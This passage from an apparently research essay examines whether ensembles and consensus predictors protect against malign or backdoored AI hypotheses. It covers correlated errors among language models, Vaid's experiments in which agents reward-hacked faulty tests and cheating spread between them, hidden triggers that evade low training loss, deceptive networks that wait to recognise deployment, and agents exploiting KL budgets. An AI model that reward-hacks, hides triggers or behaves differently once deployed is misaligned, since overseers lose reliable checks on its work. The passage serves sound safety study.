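A common cause can also make failure more likely without making it certain. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) analyses a case in which each model has a score on each question and errs when the score is below a cutoff. A share $\rho$ of the variation in scores is common to all the models, for example because some questions are harder than others. If each model's error rate is $e$, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

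$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(e)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

as the number of models grows, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $e=0.1$ and $\rho=0.5$, this is 3.5 percent, so no number of extra voters can bring the error rate below that. The chance that every model errs has no such floor, but it falls slowly. It is about 0.6 percent for five models and 0.003 percent for a hundred, which is still higher than for five independent models.

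### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, separate teams write the same program and a vote decides between the programs' outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether programs from separate teams fail independently.

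Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked alone from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

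Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if each program had failed independently at its own rate. Eight failed together on two of the inputs.

No more than eight of the 27 versions ever failed on the same input, so a vote among all of them would always have been right. Real systems use far fewer versions. Knight and Leveson's counts let us calculate the average result across all possible teams of three.

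| Failures per million inputs | If independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| A single version | 702 | 702 |
| At least two of three | 1.1 | 37 |
| All three | 0.0002 | 1.1 |

A majority vote could therefore be wrong on up to 37 inputs in a million, and a rule that requires all three versions to agree could be wrong on about one in a million. Both rules are much more reliable than a single version, although the unanimity rule would abstain on about 0.2 percent of inputs. Assuming that the versions fail independently would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 30 under majority voting and about 7,000 under unanimity.

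About half of the faults occurred in more than one program, and each common fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people go wrong in the same places. They caution that their result comes from a single application and doesn't show that N-version programming never works. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed it.

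Some of the systems that Knight and Leveson describe already worked like consensus predictors. The Airbus A310 controlled its wing flaps and slats with two programs and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by more than a set amount, because the crew could land safely without it. On a Swedish railway, a disagreement between programs turned the signals red. These designs depend on having a safe fallback, and they give no protection when both programs make the same mistake.

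Interest in the method is returning. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that cost was always a major obstacle, and that language models have made extra versions of a program cheap. But versions all written by similar models may share more faults than the students' programs did.

### Wrong answers that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On 14,042 multiple-choice questions with answers from 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from picking at random among the three wrong options. On another set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random picking.

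Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on the first set and 7 on the second. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across different companies and designs. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. One pair in Kim and colleagues' data, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. A designer who picks models from different companies could therefore include near-duplicates without knowing it.

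Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even unrelated people would often choose the same one. And agreement is useful even if two models that are both wrong give the same answer 60 percent of the time. Suppose each model is wrong on 20 percent of four-option questions, and one being wrong doesn't make the other more likely to be. Both would then be wrong on 4 percent of questions and give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of those. Acting only when they agree would reduce wrong answers from 20 percent of questions to 2.4 percent. The real figure would be higher, because models tend to fail on the same hard questions.

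*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on a benchmark of Colombian law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. The paper concludes that greater reliability has to come from better models or from giving them sources, not from consensus.

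That conclusion holds for a vote that always produces an answer. But on 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so a system that answered only when all 15 agreed would have been wrong on at most 1.6 percent, compared with 15.7 percent for the vote. It would also have abstained whenever any model disagreed, which could be very often with 15 models of varying quality.

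Shared errors also reduce the number of votes that really count. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, uses a standard formula for the number of independent votes that $n$ models with correlation $\rho$ are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

The average of ten models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 is about as reliable as the average of 1.8 independent models, and adding more models with the same correlation never raises that number above two. This calculation measures the reliability of an average, so it gives little information about how often all the models fail at once.

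Researchers disagree about how to find models with different errors. *Hidden Clones* treats models from the same family as the main source of duplicate votes. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which tested models as judges of other models' answers, found judges from different providers about as correlated as judges from the same one. This fits the small effect of a shared company in Kim and colleagues' data. The best combinations of judges mixed leading commercial models with models whose weights anyone can download. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more optimistic about agreement between independently trained models. It says that selecting answers by agreement can beat process reward models, which are trained to grade each step of a solution, but that this depends above all on low correlation between the models' errors.

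These studies measure ordinary mistakes on questions with known answers. A malign model could answer every question correctly and still err at a chosen moment, so low correlation on a benchmark is no evidence against a shared trigger. High correlation is more informative because it suggests that the models learned much the same things from much the same data, possibly including a hidden flaw.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

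Models that can see each other's work have another way to fail together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents based on six leading models. Reward hacking means getting a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. It could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or break the instructions by writing code designed to pass the test.

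Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 94 percent cheated after the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work. When an AI reviewer checked each submission, it rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

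Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, with one agent planted to cheat in every round. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later.

The members of a fixed ensemble don't see each other's answers, so cheating can't spread between them in this way. But a sentence in a prompt they all receive could affect them all, as another of Vaid's results suggests. In the first round, before there was any cheating to copy, 33 percent of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when given the sentence, compared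 with 4 of 68 without it and with an empty record.

The effect on an ensemble of five can be large even if the agents are otherwise independent. At the lower rate, all five would cheat together on fewer than one in a million tasks, and a majority would cheat on 0.2 percent. At the higher rate, all five would cheat on 1.7 percent of tasks and a majority on 39 percent. A rule that compares exact text might still abstain when the agents cheat together, because every cheating agent wrote its own code in the experiment where Vaid checked this.

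Keeping earlier work out of the prompt may help too. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. The rate was 32 percent for agents whose first problem had an empty record, and 39 percent for fresh agents that took over with only the previous agent's notes.

Outside experiments, it is hard to tell contagion from a common cause. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the Cooperative AI Foundation describes a swarm of agents in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a message board. But an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents that read it may already have been more inclined to cheat. Separating the agents would stop any spread but wouldn't remove an inclination they already shared.

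Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and when it saw a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. An honest agent in one of Vaid's teams could only warn the rest, and once the record showed an accepted cheat, 82 percent cheated despite a warning. One honest model can block the cheat by itself if the group requires unanimity, but it would usually lose a majority vote. If the other four members of a group of five each cheated independently 94 percent of the time, cheaters would form a majority on 98 percent of tasks.

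But a designer may not know in advance which model to rely on. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier model in the same series, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

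## Whether a sound hypothesis stays in the running

A sound hypothesis can prevent a consensus predictor's errors only while it remains among the hypotheses the predictor consults. A top-set learner selects these by posterior weight, and Theorem 2 covers only a hypothesis that matches the demonstrator exactly. The fixed limit on Solomonoff induction's total error relies on a similar assumption, called realizability, that the true process is among the hypotheses. Demski thinks this is unrealistic for anything as complicated as a person. If every hypothesis is wrong about something, a harmless one can lose its place to a malign one that is wrong about different things.

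Cohen chose imitation partly to make realizability plausible. A predictor that models the whole world has to model the computer it runs on, whereas an imitator can be bigger than the person it imitates. Demski replied that there would still be far too many candidates to check. Even if a brain had only 100 neurons with 10 meaningfully different configurations each, there would be $10^{100}$ possible brains, and checking them all for an exact copy would take $10^{100}$ times the processing power of a brain. Cohen accepted that nobody could do this in practice and said he meant that the approach was realistic in theory.

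### Flowers and butter

Demski's example is a learner that imitates a woman called Sally, who has opinions about flowers, butter, salt and many other small things, none of which can be inferred from the others. After a while, the 100 leading hypotheses all predict her well in ordinary situations, and each also contains a lucky guess about one of her quirks. A harmless hypothesis, Ted, is right about flowers, and a malign one, Jerry, is right about butter. Then butter unexpectedly becomes the focus of Sally's life, and Ted falls far behind Jerry and leaves the top set. Ted would have stayed if flowers had come up instead. If the other harmless hypotheses have also dropped out, the malign ones can agree on a wrong prediction, and no hypothesis in the top set will disagree.

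Suppose Sally chooses butter over margarine 90 percent of the time. Jerry gives that choice a probability of 0.9, and Ted gives it 0.5. Each time she chooses butter, Jerry's weight relative to Ted's grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Each time she chooses margarine, it shrinks by a factor of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. If the two start level and she chooses butter 18 times out of 20, the ratio becomes

$$1.8^{18}\times 0.2^{2}\approx 1{,}574.$$

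Ted then has about 0.06 percent of their combined weight, which is too little to be in the top set if the threshold $\alpha$ is 0.001. A top-set learner observes Sally's choice only when it queries her. With these probabilities it queries her on 40 percent of butter questions, so it needs about 50 questions to observe 20 choices.

Lowering the threshold $\alpha$ delays Ted's exit but doesn't prevent it. Ted loses 0.53 bits per observed choice on average, so it drops out after about 19 choices if $\alpha$ is one in a thousand and after about 38 if $\alpha$ is one in a million. Ted might learn about butter before then, but that would only stop the losses. It can catch up only on questions where Jerry does worse than Ted.

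The proof of Theorem 2 breaks down here because it requires that the inverse of the sound hypothesis's weight doesn't rise in expectation. For a hypothesis that matches Sally, her probabilities cancel out of the calculation. For Ted they don't. When Ted and Jerry are level, their average probabilities are 0.7 for butter and 0.3 for margarine, and the inverse of Ted's weight grows on average by a factor of

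$$0.9\times\frac{0.7}{0.5}+0.1\times\frac{0.3}{0.5}=1.32.$$

### A harmless twin for every guess

Cohen replied to Demski that gaps in knowledge should affect harmless and malign hypotheses alike. If a malign hypothesis is right about butter and wrong about flowers, there should also be a harmless one with the same strengths and weaknesses. The run of butter questions would then raise the weights of Jerry and its harmless counterpart by the same factor, because the two make the same predictions until Jerry errs on purpose. If the counterpart starts with a thousandth of Jerry's weight, it will still have a thousandth afterward, and a threshold somewhat below that could keep it in the top set. The outcome therefore depends again on the relative prior weight of harmless and malign hypotheses.

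This argument assumes a search through all reasonable hypotheses. Cohen conceded that a more efficient search might find Jerry and miss the twin, and he didn't claim to have a method that reliably finds the harmless versions.

Demski also saw no reason why any one hypothesis should be best. Without a true hypothesis, the top-ranked hypotheses can keep changing places forever, and the gaps between them can grow without limit. A harmless hypothesis could therefore fall below any fixed rank. Cohen accepted this for a fixed list of hypotheses and an infinite run, but he didn't expect intelligent systems to behave like that. A system with one hypothesis that was right about butter and another that was right about flowers could easily combine them. And in a finite run, some harmless hypothesis will be the best at the end. Hypotheses rarely recover from a vanishingly small weight, so the weight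 of that harmless hypothesis probably never fell that low, and a designer could set $\alpha$ to allow for its lowest weight. But the designer has to choose $\alpha$ before the run, without knowing what that weight will be.

### Bayes' rule when every hypothesis is wrong

An example in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows how much the relative weight of two equally wrong hypotheses can swing. Under one hypothesis, a coin lands heads 20 percent of the time, and under the other, 80 percent. The coin is actually fair. Each flip changes the hypotheses' relative weight by a factor of four, or two bits. After 10,000 flips, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that one of them is more than 200 bits ahead.

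If these were the only hypotheses in a top-set learner with $\alpha$ at 0.001, one of them would drop out as soon as the numbers of heads and tails differed by five, which takes 25 observed flips on average. With $\alpha$ at one in a trillion, it takes an average of 400. The learner would then have only one hypothesis in its top set and would never query again, so later flips couldn't bring the other one back. If one hypothesis were harmless and the other malign, chance alone would decide which one remained.

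Larger hypothesis classes contain more bad hypotheses that could predict well by luck. Grünwald and van Ommen cite a 2007 proof by Grünwald and Langford that in some classification problems with infinitely many hypotheses, Bayes' rule keeps most of the weight on bad ones forever, though not always on the same one.

The problem also appeared in an ordinary task, fitting a curve to points. About half of the points lay exactly at the origin, and random noise scattered the rest around a flat line. The flat line was the best hypothesis, but all the hypotheses wrongly assumed that the noise was the same everywhere. Given polynomials of degree up to 50, Bayes' rule produced a wavy curve that predicted badly. In a similar experiment with up to 50 separate inputs instead of polynomials, the squared error of the Bayesian predictions was about three times that of the best hypothesis until about 100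 points had come in.

Grünwald and van Ommen explain that an average of several bad curves can have a lower log loss than the best single curve. Bad hypotheses can therefore together hold most of the weight, even if none of them is malign and each is worse than the one they displace.

Their repair, SafeBayes, makes each observation count for less by raising the likelihoods to a power it chooses from the data. With a power of about 0.4, it predicted well in the polynomial experiment. In the Sally example, a power of 0.5 would halve Ted's losses, so Ted would last about 38 observed choices instead of 19. Ted would still drop out eventually, because Jerry predicts Sally's butter choices better. The same power would also slow the removal of hypotheses that are wrong in ordinary ways.

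### What remains of the guarantees

Even if none of its hypotheses is true, the mixture's total log loss can still exceed that of any member by only a limited amount. The mixture will therefore do almost as well as Ted overall. But its total error no longer has a fixed limit, because Ted's own losses keep growing.

Those losses allow a malign hypothesis to err repeatedly. After about 19 butter choices, Jerry is 10 bits ahead of Ted. Suppose that at an important step, Jerry then gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 percent, while Ted is almost certain of it. The mixture gives the wrong answer a probability of 99.8 percent. The mistake erases Jerry's lead, but another 19 butter choices restore it, and Jerry can then err in the same way again. If a true hypothesis were in the mixture, Jerry could regain a lead over it only by luck.

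Solomonoff's predictor can fail to converge even when the true hypothesis is among those it considers. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends earlier proofs that this happens on certain sequences that meet a standard definition of randomness. These sequences have a combined probability of zero, so they matter much less here than a missing true hypothesis.

In the consensus design, taking the lowest probability still works without a true hypothesis as long as Ted is in the top set, because the learner then never takes an action by itself with a higher probability than Ted assigns to it. But nothing ensures that Ted stays, so the theorems that compare the learner with its demonstrator no longer apply. The limit on queries also fails, because if butter and flowers keep coming up and both hypotheses stay in the top set, the learner keeps querying Sally about 40 percent of the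 time on those subjects. Lowering $\alpha$ to keep Ted in the top set prolongs the queries.

Rules that discard a hypothesis after one wrong answer, such as Kosoy's margin rule, are even less tolerant of imperfect hypotheses. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir's consensus sampling avoids this problem because it never removes a model for predicting badly.

### Hypotheses that leave questions open

Demski thinks that infra-Bayesianism and logical induction can do better than Bayes' rule when no hypothesis is true, though he remains wary of consensus for other reasons. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. A version of Ted could state Sally's views on flowers and allow any answer about butter, so butter questions would never count against it. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner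 Alignment Problem*, Kosoy says that such a hypothesis should model only the parts of reality that the available computing power can handle. Realizability then becomes the weaker assumption that some partial description is true.

Christiano was fairly uncertain whether this would work, and Kosoy said some details still needed work. A consensus rule would also need a way to compare a hypothesis that makes no prediction about butter with one that predicts it well. Without a penalty for leaving questions open, a hypothesis that allowed everything would stay in the top set forever and could force a query at every step.

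Logical induction, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed, sets probabilities like prices in a market. Simple programs trade on statements, and the prices adjust so that none of these programs can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A program that is right about flowers needn't trade on butter, so it loses no money during a run of butter questions. But a malign program could presumably still make money on butter and spend it to distort one important price. Demski says that logical induction avoids the realizability assumption but takes an unrealistic amount of computation.

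### Paying for more than one network

An ideal Bayesian predictor considers all its hypotheses at once, whereas training normally produces one neural network. Demski therefore estimates that a consensus of 100 networks would take 100 times as much compute to train and run. He estimates that the multiple would be about 10 if a training method produces a safe system 10 percent of the time, and about 10,000 if it does so 0.01 percent of the time. These figures would be too low if the training runs were correlated. Imitating a person is harder still, because the harmless network must also predict that person as accurately as any malign network does, or it could drop out as Ted did.

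Christiano raised a similar concern in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He expected efficient algorithms to run a single hypothesis most of the time. Kosoy's margin rule would then multiply the computation needed for each prediction by about $\varepsilon/\delta$, the same ratio that limits its queries. With a ratio of $2^{10}$, each prediction would take about a thousand times as much computation.

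Cohen replied to Demski that finding the best hypothesis is most of the work and already involves considering many others, so a consensus predictor only has to keep the next-best ones. He argued that any search good enough to find a highly capable model must consider a wide range of models, and that whatever shortcuts make single-best prediction feasible should help consensus prediction too.

Demski disagreed, because deep learning improves one network in small steps and never compares a set of hypotheses side by side. A designer could save earlier versions of the network as runners-up, but they would be very similar to the final one, and many of their disagreements would be unhelpful because they would be less accurate. Any malign structure in the final network might also have been present in an early form from the beginning. Demski cited research on "lottery tickets", small parts of a network's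 random starting state that training develops.

One commenter suggested training once and then sampling about 100 hypotheses from a probability distribution over possible networks. At least one of the 100 would have to be safe on each input, but it wouldn't have to be the same one every time. Calculating that distribution exactly takes a lot of computation in deep learning, so the samples would have to come from an approximation.

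A single large language model may already contain many hypotheses, but Demski asked how anyone would check whether they agreed. Cohen answered that he had reduced inner alignment to the problem of extracting diverse models from a network. He thought this might be hard, but that ten hours of failed attempts wouldn't be enough to give up on it. Demski said people he knew had spent much longer on consensus algorithms and concluded they were a dead end.

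### Is training anything like Bayes' rule?

Hubinger first objected that Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* assumed the whole problem away. He took the theorem to be about a trained model that reasons as a perfect Bayesian, and nobody can guarantee that training will produce such a model. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that Bayes' rule in the theorem represents the training process, which chooses among models that may be malign. Hubinger withdrew the objection and later said he was much more excited about the research.

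He still had a narrower worry about local searches such as gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train neural networks. He expects people to prefer them however much computing power is available, because they are more efficient than weighing every hypothesis. A local search finds only the model that is easiest to reach, so safety depends on that model not being deceptive.

Cohen found it hard to imagine that a system could do human-level science if it settled on one easy-to-find model, because even understanding an ambiguous remark requires considering several meanings. Hubinger agreed that gradient descent can't do science directly, but thought it could find an agent that does. The alternative hypotheses would then be inside the agent, and a consensus rule could use them only if someone could extract them. A malign agent might conceal the ones that would expose it.

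Kosoy proposed training a network to abstain when it should. The network gets a reward of zero for abstaining. For a forecast, it gets

$$1-(1-a)\max_i\frac{p_i+b}{q_i+b},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability it gives to outcome $i$, $q_i$ is the true probability, and $a$ and $b$ are constants between 0 and 1. With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.01$, a perfect forecast earns 0.1, while giving a probability of 0.9 to something impossible earns about −81. The network therefore does best to answer only when it is unlikely to overestimate any outcome by much. Kosoy said the formula was probably not quite right, but she thought something like it might work.

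Kosoy would train the network entirely in artificial environments, where its mistakes do no harm. Hubinger objected that a deceptive network could behave well until it recognized the real world. Kosoy replied that it couldn't do this if the real world were effectively another draw from the same distribution as the artificial environments. Hubinger thought that any competitive system would need access to real text, which would reveal things like the year. Kosoy concluded that they disagreed about realizability, not about whether deep learning resembles Bayes' rule. Hubinger accepted that realizability was the difficulty, but he seriously doubted that the assumption would hold in practice.

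### Almost matching the mixture

Training on data from many different processes pushes a network toward the Bayesian mixture of those processes, because no other predictor has a lower expected log loss. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study what happens when the network gets close to the mixture without matching it. Let $\eta$ be the difference in expected log loss, in bits. If the true process has prior weight $w$, the network's total expected squared error is at most about

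$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

The first term is of the same order as the mixture's own bound, but the second can be far larger. With $\eta=0.01$ and $w=2^{-20}$, the first term is 20 and the second is more than 10,000. Li and Teng prove that the error can be this large, up to a constant factor, for infinitely many processes. But averaged over all processes, weighted by the prior, the imperfect match adds less than 0.01 to the total error. A network can therefore do very well in overall tests and still fail badly on a rare process.

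The proof places the network's errors after a rare history. Suppose the mixture assigns a certain history a probability of one in a million, and the network's next 10,000 predictions after it are no better than coin tosses. Replacing a prediction with a coin toss adds at most one bit to the loss, so all 10,000 add at most 10,000 bits when that history occurs, and at most 0.01 bits to the expected loss.

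By the same arithmetic, a hidden trigger adds even less to the expected loss. If the network makes one deliberate error after that history, giving the right answer a probability of 0.1 percent when the mixture is almost certain of it, the expected loss rises by only about a hundred-thousandth of a bit. So a very low training loss doesn't rule out a malign network, even if the exact mixture would be safe. It also doesn't show that an ensemble contains a sound network, since every network in it could have such a trigger.

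Li and Teng suggest giving rare but important kinds of data a larger share of the training. If one kind gets 1 percent, the second term in the bound on its average error becomes $\eta/0.01$, which in this example lowers it from more than 10,000 to 1. But the designer has to know in advance which situations are important, and a malign trigger might depend on one that nobody thought to include.

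## When predictions guide actions or change the world

Solomonoff induction's error bound applies to a predictor like a weather forecaster, who finds out whether it rained whatever the forecast was. The bound holds because every outcome counts against the hypotheses that predicted it wrongly. When an agent acts on its predictions, its choices determine which hypotheses the data can test. A false hypothesis can then keep its weight because the agent avoids the one action that would refute it. For example, someone who avoids a bridge for fear that it will collapse never finds out whether it would have held.

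### A hypothesis that nobody tests

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter first described in 2000. AIXI gives a prior weight to every computable environment and takes the action with the highest expected future reward, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

Pick any computable policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions), however foolish. Leike and Hutter construct an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever departs from $\pi$, it gets zero reward forever, which they call going to hell. They then combine the two:

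$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

This still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is a legitimate universal prior. While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts make the same predictions, so the hell environment keeps $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the weight, or 91 percent when $\varepsilon=0.1$. The agent then expects at most 0.091 from departing from $\pi$, because only the environments in the other 9 percent allow any reward afterwards. It therefore sticks to $\pi$ whenever it expects more than 0.1 from it, even if another policy would actually earn close to 1.

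Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to classes of environments that don't contain the mixture, by adding for each ordinary environment a copy that contains a hell and has much more prior weight.

A passive predictor can recover from an equally lopsided prior. Leike and Hutter point out that changing the universal machine changes the number of errors in Solomonoff prediction by only a constant, but AIXI has no such guarantee. A malign hypothesis with 1,024 times the weight of the truth loses all its weight at its first observed error, whereas the hell hypothesis can determine the agent's actions indefinitely without making an error.

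The dogmatic prior is artificial, and nobody has shown that a natural choice of machine would produce a similar one. Leike and Hutter suggest adding deliberate exploration, since a single departure from $\pi$ would refute the hell hypothesis. But some actions really are irreversible, and an agent that tries everything will eventually take one.

### Staying close to an imitator

Developers of language models usually restrict an agent by keeping it close to a policy they trust more. They first train a model to predict human text, then train it to earn reward, with a penalty equal to its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. Committing to an action that had a probability of $2^{-50}$ under the original model adds 50 bits to the penalty. If the action had zero probability, the penalty is infinite, which rules the action out.

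In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this is much less reassuring when the original is a Bayesian imitation of the trusted person. Suppose the system administrator would never delete the backups, but the imitator is unsure and gives deletion a probability of 1 percent. The imitation is excellent by the usual measure, since the administrator's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.015 bits. An agent that always deletes the backups diverges from the imitator by about 6.6 bits, which a modest penalty might allow, but its divergence from the administrator is infinite.

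Their main theorem shows how cheaply an agent can exploit such doubts. Let $U$ be the agent's goal and $E$ an event that has just happened for the first time. Write $K(\cdot)$ for the length of the shortest program that computes something. For any value $v$ below the best achievable, some policy scores above $v$ by the imitator's own estimate, and its total divergence from the imitator is at most about

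$$\Delta = K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi)+d\ \text{bits}.$$

Here $\xi$ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, which the policy search needs as an input, and $d$ is a small constant.

The proof modifies every hypothesis about the demonstrator so that, after $E$, it predicts the pursuit of $U$ instead of the demonstrator's usual behaviour. This takes about $\Delta$ extra bits. Because $E$ had never happened before, the modified hypotheses have predicted as well as the originals, so together they have at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the weight. Switching to the behaviour they predict adds at most about $\Delta$ bits to the agent's divergence from the predictor, and later actions add little or nothing. If $\Delta$ is 50, a limit of 50 bits on total divergence is therefore enough for the rest of the agent's life. Over a million actions, that averages 0.00005 bits per action.

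This makes a small malign share matter much more. A predictor that samples from the imitator would almost never produce an output with probability $2^{-50}$, but an optimiser with a 50-bit budget can produce it every time.

More training data barely helps, since it affects the limit mainly by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They add that self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. On the separate question of whether the agent's policy is harmful, they assume that near-maximal reward requires something like seizing control of the reward, and that the agent is clever enough to see this.

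Other measures of closeness can be worse. A limit on total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability, lets the agent shift as much probability as the limit allows onto the highest-scoring actions. Even when the original policy is the trusted person, the agent could then take an action that the person would never take.

### A teacher who learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. The model wrote a student's side of a conversation while an agent built on the same model wrote the teacher's. The agent earned reward when a classifier labeled the student's replies as positive in tone. The agent's architecture enforced a fixed divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

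With a budget of 20 nats, the agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and its empty replies counted as neutral, earning half the maximum reward while using very few tokens. The agent changed from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. It used much of its budget early, because once a conversation contained several silences, the original model gave further silences a higher probability. With 10 nats, the agent couldn't guarantee silence but still used almost all of its budget making it more likely.

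A budget of ten nats lets an agent commit to behaviour that the original model produces in about one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a hesitant student with silence. They also found that lengthening conversations without raising the total budget didn't make silence rarer, so a low average divergence per token gives little protection. GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89 percent of the time.

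The experiment confirms that an optimiser can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show. It doesn't test the claim that pursuing reward is simple, because silence is simple for other reasons. Mixtral also isn't an explicit Bayesian imitator, and the optimiser caused bad teaching rather than a catastrophe.

### Planning for the worst case

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring closeness to the top-set learner that Cohen developed with Hutter and Nanda. If $\mu$ is the true model of the demonstrator and $\nu_\alpha$ takes the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives, then $\nu_\alpha\le\mu$ for every action while $\mu$ is in the set. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

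$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)\ \ge\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

Any policy within the budget is therefore at least as close to the demonstrator as the designer intended. In the backup example, the true model assigns deletion zero probability, so no finite budget allows it. Cohen and colleagues summarize the principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

Sometimes the models will disagree so much that no action fits the budget, and the agent has to stop or ask for help. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to build such an imitator. They thought an ensemble might be a step toward one, but they were reluctant to endorse using an ensemble where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities.

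Worst-case reasoning can also apply to models of the world. The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) chooses the policy with the best expected reward under the least favourable of its leading world-models, and sometimes lets a mentor act instead. Without the mentor, this agent would be even easier to trap than AIXI. A hell hypothesis with 2 percent of the weight would hardly affect an average, but if it is among the leading models, the worst-case value of departing from $\pi$ is zero. If the mentor departs from $\pi$ and nothing terrible happens, that rules out the hypothesis, provided that consequences don't depend on who acts. The agent may still never learn about safe actions that the mentor avoids.

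Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use similar reasoning for a guard that estimates whether a proposed action would cause harm. If the true theory has prior weight $P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true chance of harm never exceeds

$$\max_i\ \frac{P(i\mid \text{data})\;P(\text{harm}\mid i)}{\delta\,P(i^*)}.$$

As with the top-set learner, the true theory's posterior weight is unlikely ever to fall below $\delta P(i^*)$. As long as it doesn't, the true theory's term in the maximum is at least the true chance of harm. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.01 and the true theory's prior weight is 0.001. A theory that predicts certain harm then keeps the limit at 1 percent or more, even with only one ten-millionth of the posterior weight. If the true theory's prior weight is instead $2^{-100}$, the limit is useful only if every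 theory's posterior weight times its predicted chance of harm is below about $10^{-32}$.

The guard could instead use the highest risk that any leading theory predicts, with the threshold for inclusion low enough that the true theory very probably stays among them. A malign theory can then block useful actions by predicting disaster, but it can't get an action approved if the true theory predicts too much risk.

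### When the right answer does the damage

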